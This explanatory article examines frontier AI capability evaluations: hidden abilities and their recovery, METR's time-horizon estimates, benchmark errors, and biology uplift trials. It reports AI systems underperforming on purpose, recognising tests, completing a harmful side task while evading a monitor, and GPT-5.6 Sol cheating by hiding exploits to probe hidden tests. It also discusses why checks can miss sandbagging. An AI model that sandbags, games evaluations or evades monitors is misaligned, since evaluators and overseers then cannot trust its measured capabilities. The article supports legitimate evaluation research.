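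Even then, the team classified only two of the five models correctly, because models that weren't hiding abilities sometimes improved too. A jump in score after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding something, but a developer deciding whether the model has reached a threshold often doesn't need to know. If training on one example raises a model to a dangerous level, someone else who can train it may be able to do the same, whatever the reason for its earlier low score.

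Testers may also have to assess a model more capable than they are, whose work they can't reliably check. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes an experiment by Ryd and colleagues that simulates this. One team trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to give plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time. The other team tried to restore its performance on mathematics, science and programming problems using much weaker models and ten verified answers.

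| How the testers trained the model | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| On answers from a weak model (GPT-4o-mini) | 85–94% |
| On answers from a very weak model (Llama 3.1 8B), mathematics only | 40% |
| On ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| By reinforcement learning alone | Little or none in almost every run |
| On weak or very weak answers, followed by reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning failed on its own because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weaker model grading them. When the testers rewarded only verified answers, the model never tried a correct one. Training the model on examples beforehand broke its habit of answering wrongly, so there were then correct answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce. This gives testers a way around the failure that Greenblatt and colleagues saw in 2024, at least for problems with a definite answer.

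### Could a model underperform without anyone training it to?

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Anthropic is most concerned about it in dangerous capability evaluations, where a high score could trigger safeguards that limit what the model may do. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's 2026 Risk Report says a model could underperform because a human told it to or because it chose to. The report adds that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

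There is growing evidence that models recognize tests and act differently because of it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of transcripts from an automated behavioral audit, Claude Mythos 5.2's internal state showed an awareness of the test that influenced one of its choices. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic said little or nothing about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task 34% of the time, but 7% of the time when told that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same message barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

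Both findings concern how a model behaves, and neither shows a model hiding a dangerous ability. But they make that possibility harder to dismiss, because a model has to recognize a test before it can selectively underperform on it.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 in two ways. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability evaluations for refusals, deliberate mistakes and signs that Opus had considered either. A researcher reviewed the transcripts that Sonnet flagged and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic also compared versions of Opus saved at different points in training, because a model that begins sandbagging partway through should start to score lower. Scores fell clearly on eight of about 200 tasks. Refusals explained three of these drops, and Anthropic had harmless explanations for three more. The other two were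 on tasks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic did not fully understand them. After a brief investigation, it attributed both drops to harmless variation in behavior.

If a grader finds no sandbagging in 1,000 random transcripts, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the transcripts contain it, provided the grader recognizes every case. If it recognizes only one in ten, the limit rises to about 3%, and if it recognizes none, the check provides no information. This is a realistic concern, because testers could find no suspicious behavior in the transcripts of one of Taylor and colleagues' underperforming models. Comparing versions of a model can also miss sandbagging, because a model that underperformed equally at every stage would show no drop, and one that was improving for other reasons might not either.

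Anthropic concedes that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected" if the model never puts its intention into words. It considers this unlikely in current models, because it expects a model that consistently underperformed to reveal its intention at least sometimes. Taylor and colleagues also think current models may be unlikely to escape basic monitoring. In *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether anyone should count on models continuing to reveal their intentions, and suspects they would stop just when the danger became serious. A check that finds no sandbagging is therefore somewhat reassuring about today's models, but it will be less so as models get better at concealing their intentions.

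### How much reassurance does a negative result give?

The value of a negative result depends on how often the test misses a capable model. Suppose that before testing its model Larch, a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that it has a certain dangerous capability. The test correctly clears 95% of models that lack the capability, but poor elicitation causes it to miss 40% of those that have it. If the test clears Larch, Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, puts the chance that Larch has the capability at about 15%.

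Imagine 1,000 models in Larch's position. Of these, 300 have the capability and 700 do not. The test clears 120 of the capable models (40% of 300) and 665 of the others (95% of 700), so it clears 785 in total. If Larch is one of the 785, the probability that it has the capability is

120 / 785 ≈ 15%

The negative result has halved the developer's estimate, but about one in seven of the cleared models is capable. If better elicitation reduces the misses to 10%, the test clears only 30 capable models, and the probability that Larch is capable falls to 30 / 695, or about 4%, even though the model and its negative result are the same.

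The developer would learn more from a positive result. With the weaker elicitation, the test flags 180 capable models and 35 incapable ones, so a flagged model has an 84% chance of being capable. The 35 are the 5% of incapable models that the test wrongly flags, for example because its questions had leaked into their training data.

Repeating the test doesn't necessarily help. If a second test also misses 40% of capable models, but for reasons unrelated to the first, a second negative result lowers the probability that Larch has the capability from about 15% to about 7%. But if the first test missed the capability because Larch refused or underperformed, the second will probably miss it for the same reason, and the probability will stay near 15%. Testers learn more from trying a new method of elicitation, such as fine-tuning after prompting has failed, than from repeating the old one.

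The 40% and 10% are invented, and nobody knows the real figures. Someone who trusts a developer's elicitation and someone who doesn't can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same negative result.

### Can enough effort put a limit on the gap?

Some researchers think that testers with full access to a model can put a limit on the abilities they might have missed. Le and colleagues cite an argument by Che and colleagues (2025) that prompting gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, while altering its weights or activations gives a more cautious estimate, closer to an upper bound. The reasoning is that an attacker who can only prompt a model on the developer's servers has fewer ways to bring out an ability than the developer does. If the developer fine-tunes the model and still can't make it perform a dangerous task, that attacker is less likely to succeed.

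Much of the evidence for this view comes from the experiments on hidden abilities. With good examples, fine-tuning usually recovered most or all of the hidden performance, and sometimes exceeded it. In the auditing game, the underperforming model that the testers caught through fine-tuning always scored higher after fine-tuning than it did with its password. The method therefore overestimated the hidden ability, which is better in a safety test than underestimating it.

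Developers can also give a model more help than it would have in practice. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. It succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and 46% of the time when the model could plan in private. Anthropic treated the 46% as an approximate upper bound on what the model could achieve in that test.

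A critic could reply that abilities researchers lock on purpose are unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models. Models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, but still only a small number. A model that underperforms strategically might be even harder to unlock, because it could adapt to the testers' efforts. Circuit-broken models already show that a method can work almost perfectly on one kind of lock and fail completely on another.

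Good examples may also be unavailable where they matter most. If a model can do something that no human expert can, nobody can write a correct answer for it to learn from. Ryd and colleagues showed that weak help can be enough, but they used problems whose answers someone could check, whereas a plan for a new kind of weapon has no known correct answer to compare it with. Fine-tuning also can't reveal what a model will be able to do with tools or scaffolds that don't exist yet.

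The case for a limit is therefore strongest where testers can fine-tune the model on correct answers to the same kind of task, and where they care about what it can do with the tools available at the time. A developer could check its own testers with the method of Greenblatt and colleagues, by hiding an ability in a copy of its model, mixing that copy with unaltered ones, and measuring how often the testers miss it. This would replace the invented 40% in the Larch example with a measured figure. That figure would probably be too low, because an ability that someone hid on purpose may be easier to recover than one that nobody knows is there.

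## Why do evaluators reach different results on the same model?

Evaluators who are equally good at bringing out a model's abilities can still publish very different results. They may disagree about which runs count as successes, fit different statistical models to the same scores, use tests that contain mistakes, or have access to different versions of the model. METR's time horizon estimates are a useful example because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data and has written in detail about the estimates' weaknesses.

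### How METR estimates a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the test METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks. It set each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one unusually slow person. If nobody had finished a task, a researcher estimated its length. The model attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

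METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Suppose a model called Larch has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and a *β* of 0.8. The formula gives it a 75% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 25% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is 42 minutes.

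Time horizons are averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Does a run count if the model cheated?

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

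METR calculated Sol's time horizon under three different rules for these runs.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose Larch attempts a long task eight times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester discards those runs, and 63% if cheating counts as success. If Larch cheats on all eight attempts, the tester records 0%, no success rate, or 100%, respectively.

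METR's usual rule, which counts cheating runs as failures, credits a model only for work it has shown it can do. But the rule can underestimate a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly. Discarding the runs avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon. This is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes treats finding a hole in a test as equivalent to doing hours of engineering. It also produces a time horizon about nine times as long as the longest task in the suite.

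METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. All of them depend on catching the cheating, which METR does with keyword searches, language models and human reviewers. METR also believes that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might see less cheating. The ranking of models also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

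METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That may well have been right, but because METR's own test had not produced a usable number, METR based the conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on an extrapolation from the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Why a few long tasks make the estimate unstable

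Time horizons are uncertain even when nobody disputes the scoring. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and others that it usually fails. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has very few tasks that the most capable models fail. Only 31 of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. Five take at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder.

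METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours and the interval 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. A developer that had set its threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, could not rule out that either model had reached it. Lee adds that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and that nobody could tell whether the jump was real or a statistical artifact.

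METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping: it draws random samples from its data and refits the curve to each one. It first draws from about 80 families of similar tasks, then from the tasks within each family, then from the attempts at each task. Because the same family can be drawn more than once, any given family is missing from about 37% of the samples. If a missing family contained some of the few long tasks that the model failed, the sample has little evidence of the model's upper limit, and the estimated time horizon can jump.

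Very short tasks can distort the estimate too. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. A steep curve implies that such failures almost never happen, so they make the fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve drops below 80% success at a shorter task length, but below 50% at a longer one. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR tested this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

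A mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. Its software penalized large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR then examined other choices an analyst could reasonably have made, and ErnestScribbler (2026) examined some more in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*.

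| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep curves | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using a different type of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Excluding tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Treating tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10–15% lower for recent models |
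| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Taking account of people who failed the tasks (ErnestScribbler) | 28–47% higher |

The task lengths are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths therefore probably include many whose true length is shorter, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. But METR averages only the successful human attempts. People who gave up would presumably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler's correction for this raises the estimates.

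Most of the alternatives METR tried for its statistical model gave estimates within its published confidence intervals, and METR thinks the choice of tasks causes more uncertainty than the choice of statistical model. But readers often remember only the estimate, not the interval. One of the main researchers behind the measurements wrote in a METR note on their limitations (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

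These choices affect the estimated rate of progress much less than they affect any one model's time horizon. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the normal differences between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's time horizon but leaves the rate of growth unchanged. Evaluators can therefore agree about how fast models are improving but disagree about whether a particular model has passed a fixed limit.

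Equal increases in time horizon may not represent equal increases in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible model and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

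### How mistakes in a test change the score

Errors in a test's answer key can also distort scores, usually lowering those of capable models by marking their correct answers as mistakes. Training on the test raises a model's score, because the model can remember answers it couldn't have worked out.

The two errors can also offset each other, so that nobody looking at the score would suspect a problem. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of a 200-question test, but the key is wrong for one question in ten. The model will score about 72%. Now suppose its training data included 50 of the questions with the key's answers. It gets all 50 marked correct, including those where the key is wrong, and about 108 of the other 150. Its total is 158, or 79%, one point below its true ability.

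OpenAI found both kinds of error in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software-repair problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

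That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any among the problems that OpenAI didn't audit. If the faulty tests rejected every correct solution except the published one, an honest programmer who solved every problem in some other way would score at most 84%. A model could score higher by remembering the published solutions, so a very high score could reflect contamination as much as skill.

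Mistakes are also common in tests that experts write carefully. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Problems that only a few specialists can solve are hard to check because the same specialists have to check them, and tests of dangerous capabilities have this difficulty too. Instructions can also be faulty. According to Metavert, researchers found in January 2026 that some agents lost marks for aiming at the score their instructions named.

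Contamination is harder to prove than a wrong answer key. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the time horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. This drop could be a sign of contamination, though five machine-learning research tasks account for almost all of it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus had memorized these five. METR suspects that the model is just unusually good at this type of work.

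Keeping the tasks private doesn't fully solve the problem either. *how to game the metr plot*, a critique of METR's earlier suite, noted that the suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range and that their topics were public. A developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar work, without seeing the tasks and possibly without meaning to. The model would have improved at those topics, but the higher time horizon would exaggerate its improvement at everything else.

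### What outside evaluators can't see

Outside evaluators usually have less time and information than the developer. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a time horizon, and it has skipped some major models. The model may also change after the test. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, applies to an early version. An evaluator who can use only the public version may measure its refusals rather than its abilities. AISI avoided this when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking abilities. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the OpenAI models in the test lacked the guardrails of the public versions.

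METR had fairly good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffold. In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the same approval requirement.

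METR's study of Anthropic shows how access to internal data can change an evaluator's conclusion. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, including test scores for three unreleased models that were better than any public one. METR estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump when Mythos appeared. That argument no longer worked once the internal models were included.

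In August 2026, Anthropic said that its models had not reached its threshold for AI research, which is two years of progress in one year. After reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that the models appeared to have crossed it. Some of this difference may reflect real progress between August and October. Outsiders can't easily judge how much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But full access might not have produced agreement. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

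Evaluators with the same access can still disagree because they choose different tasks. Even a single organization can form very different impressions of the same models this way. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch tried six models, including these two, on real work from its own office, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

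### Which disagreements would more data settle?

More data would settle many of the disputes about time horizons. When METR increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times (METR, Time Horizon 1.1 announcement, 2026). METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks, so paying more people to attempt them would replace many guesses with measurements. Evaluators can also correct answer keys, write new private tasks and run each task more often. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), an update METR published in November 2026, includes tasks much longer than those in the old suite.

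Longer tasks won't resolve every disagreement. In the same update, METR also added tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluators could agree on every score and still disagree about what the model is capable of. Someone who thinks AI research is mostly programming and running experiments will give more weight to the long technical tasks, while someone who thinks it depends on choosing the right question will give more weight to the failures on judgment tasks.

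Critics of METR's earlier results made a similar objection. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to reveal much about real work, because a program has to be able to score them and they involve no other people or agents. He also thinks that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. A larger sample would address only part of that criticism, because METR would still have to decide whose time to measure. It compares models with a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer, who would take longer than someone who already knows the project. Using times from people who know the project would reduce the measured length of every task and lower every time horizon.

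Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* prioritizes data from inside AI companies. It argues that the length of OpenAI research tasks that the company's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Such data is better evidence of what models contribute to a company today, but it is less useful for a capability threshold, which concerns what a model could do, because employees may not yet have learned to use the model well or may not trust it with their longest tasks.

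The right way to count cheating also depends on the danger that a threshold describes. A model that escapes a restricted environment to read a hidden file has demonstrated a real hacking skill, and an attacker doesn't care whether it followed the rules of a test. For a cybersecurity threshold, that run may deserve to count as a success, though at a different task from the one the tester set. For an AI research threshold, a model that fakes its results has produced nothing useful, so that run should count as a failure. Evaluators could reduce these disputes by stating how they will count cheating before they see the scores, since otherwise they can choose the rule that gives the answer they prefer.

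## Do high scores on biology tests mean that a model could help someone build a weapon?

A high score on a biology test shows that a model has knowledge that would be useful to someone building a weapon, but it doesn't show that the person could build one. Written tests cover knowledge and planning. Building a weapon also takes materials, equipment, a lot of time and tacit skill, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words.

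The work also has several stages, and failing at any of them ends the project. Suppose a project has five stages, and someone working alone has a 50% chance of completing each one. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose the hypothetical model Larch raises the chance to 90% at each of the two stages that are mostly planning, but doesn't change it at the three that are mostly manual work. The overall chance rises to 0.9² × 0.5³, or about 10%.

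If one of the manual stages had only a 1% chance of success, the overall chance would rise from about 0.06% to 0.2%. The uplift would still be a little over threefold, but the project would be fifty times less likely to succeed. Someone who knows only how well Larch plans can't tell these two cases apart.

### Tests in which models beat experts

Some of the best evidence on what models know comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute tested models on more than 280 open-ended biology questions that it keeps private. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. On questions about fixing failed biology experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

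Some of AISI's tests come closer to laboratory work. One set of questions combines photographs with the sort of description a novice might give when an experiment goes wrong, and models first beat experts on it in mid-2025. AISI also asked models to write protocols, or step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and confirmed in a laboratory that some were feasible. This doesn't show that a novice could carry them out.

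The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test, even in the experts' own specialties. A correct answer must identify every true statement in a list of four to ten, so guessing succeeds about once in 16 tries on the shortest lists and once in a thousand on the longest. Experts averaged only 22%, so a model could beat most of them and still get many questions wrong. A novice might spend weeks acting on a wrong answer that an expert might notice.

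### Do novices do better on paper with a model?

A model's test score doesn't measure how much it helps a person, so researchers also run uplift trials, which compare people working with and without a model. In one, AISI asked non-experts to write a virology protocol. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people with a model as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

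Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and not having them. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with models or without. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Overall, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

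On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while the experts scored 22%. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three tests that had an expert score. The comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use a model.

Two other results from the study suggest limits on what novices gain from models. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%, which means that much of the models' ability didn't show up in the novices' answers. On a long virology design task, novices with models scored 53%, slightly below the 58% for novices without them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving both groups the key published paper removed the main advantage of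 having a model, which was finding the right information. Refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected that task, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Developers' own trials have mostly been small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called this decision precautionary.

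OpenAI published a larger trial in January 2024, in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on planning tasks with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the experts' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

### What happened in a real laboratory

The largest test of whether these gains carry over to physical work is a randomized trial by the research nonprofit Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 at random to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. (These are filters that block dangerous answers.)

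The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone with low-risk materials on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

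The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so. The table shows these figures and the results for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the trial team.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
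| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main result therefore rests on nine people. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8%. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

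The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the odds of success 64% of the time. By a standard approximation, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% 80% of the time would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

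The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, using the many successes at growing cells to help estimate the effect on tasks where few people succeeded. They estimated that AI models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as for the main result by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI models help at all at about 86%. But this analysis carries less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers decided on it after the trial. It also assumes that the effect on one task helps predict the effect on the others, which may be wrong if AI models are good at explaining how to grow cells but poor at choosing pieces of DNA.

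Other results also lean towards a modest benefit. People with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner than those without, and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people must pass the early steps of a task to reach the later ones, so an early lead tends to persist. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without. This was the only statistically significant difference in success at any task, and the researchers had not adjusted for making several comparisons.

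The trial therefore neither shows uplift nor rules it out, because both intervals include the possibility of no effect and the possibility of a doubling. Hong and colleagues can reasonably say that uplift of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely, but only for novices using mid-2025 models under the trial's conditions. People who accept the figure of 1.42 could still disagree about whether it counts as "meaningful" assistance under OpenAI's definition.

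Averages may also hide the results of the most capable people, who pose the danger. In the internet group, 12% produced the virus, which required growing cells first, and 18% assembled the DNA. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, only about 2% would have completed all three core tasks. The actual figure was three times that, so a few able people probably succeeded at all three. Nine such people are too few to show how much a model helps them.

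### Why the gains were smaller in the laboratory

The next table compares the three studies of novices.

| Study | Task | Measure | Uplift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Writing a protocol | Odds of success | 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer-based biology tasks | Odds of success | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | Success rate | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
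| Hong and colleagues | Typical laboratory task (estimated afterwards) | Success rate | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and they grow faster than the success rate. If half of the people without a model succeed, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the success rate to 82%, which is only 1.6 times as high. The two measures are closer when success is rare. Zhang and colleagues report 4.16 times greater accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. That increase is still well above anything Hong and colleagues found, so the gap is probably real.

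The participants' records suggest some reasons for this. People could get good step-by-step instructions for growing cells from the models, but for assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models first requested materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones at about the same rate as everyone else. AISI had found a similar weakness in its own tests, where models could look up the pieces of a DNA design but struggled to put them together in the right order.

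Some of the knowledge may also be easier to show than to describe. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Four in ten people with models never uploaded an image to one, although many laboratory problems are visible. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models came to think that models would have helped them more.

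It isn't clear whether using a model more would have helped. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no figures, and the most persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often, regardless of the model's answers.

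### Stronger models arrive before a trial ends

The laboratory trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only after more than two thirds of the sessions were over, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. Few participants could have made much use of either model. By the time the paper appeared on February 18, 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through their study, and only 11% of participants used it.

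Six days after the paper appeared, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It gave this delay as one reason for what it called a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. It said it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" (physical laboratory work), but that the results remained ambiguous, especially because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

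Anthropic didn't name the trial, but it was probably the one by Hong and colleagues, who thank four Anthropic employees for help with its design and operations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, helped fund it. Hong and colleagues also describe earlier hands-on studies, including Anthropic's, as small or short, so the word "extensive" doesn't fit them well. But neither organization has confirmed the connection in these documents, and Hong and colleagues also thank staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

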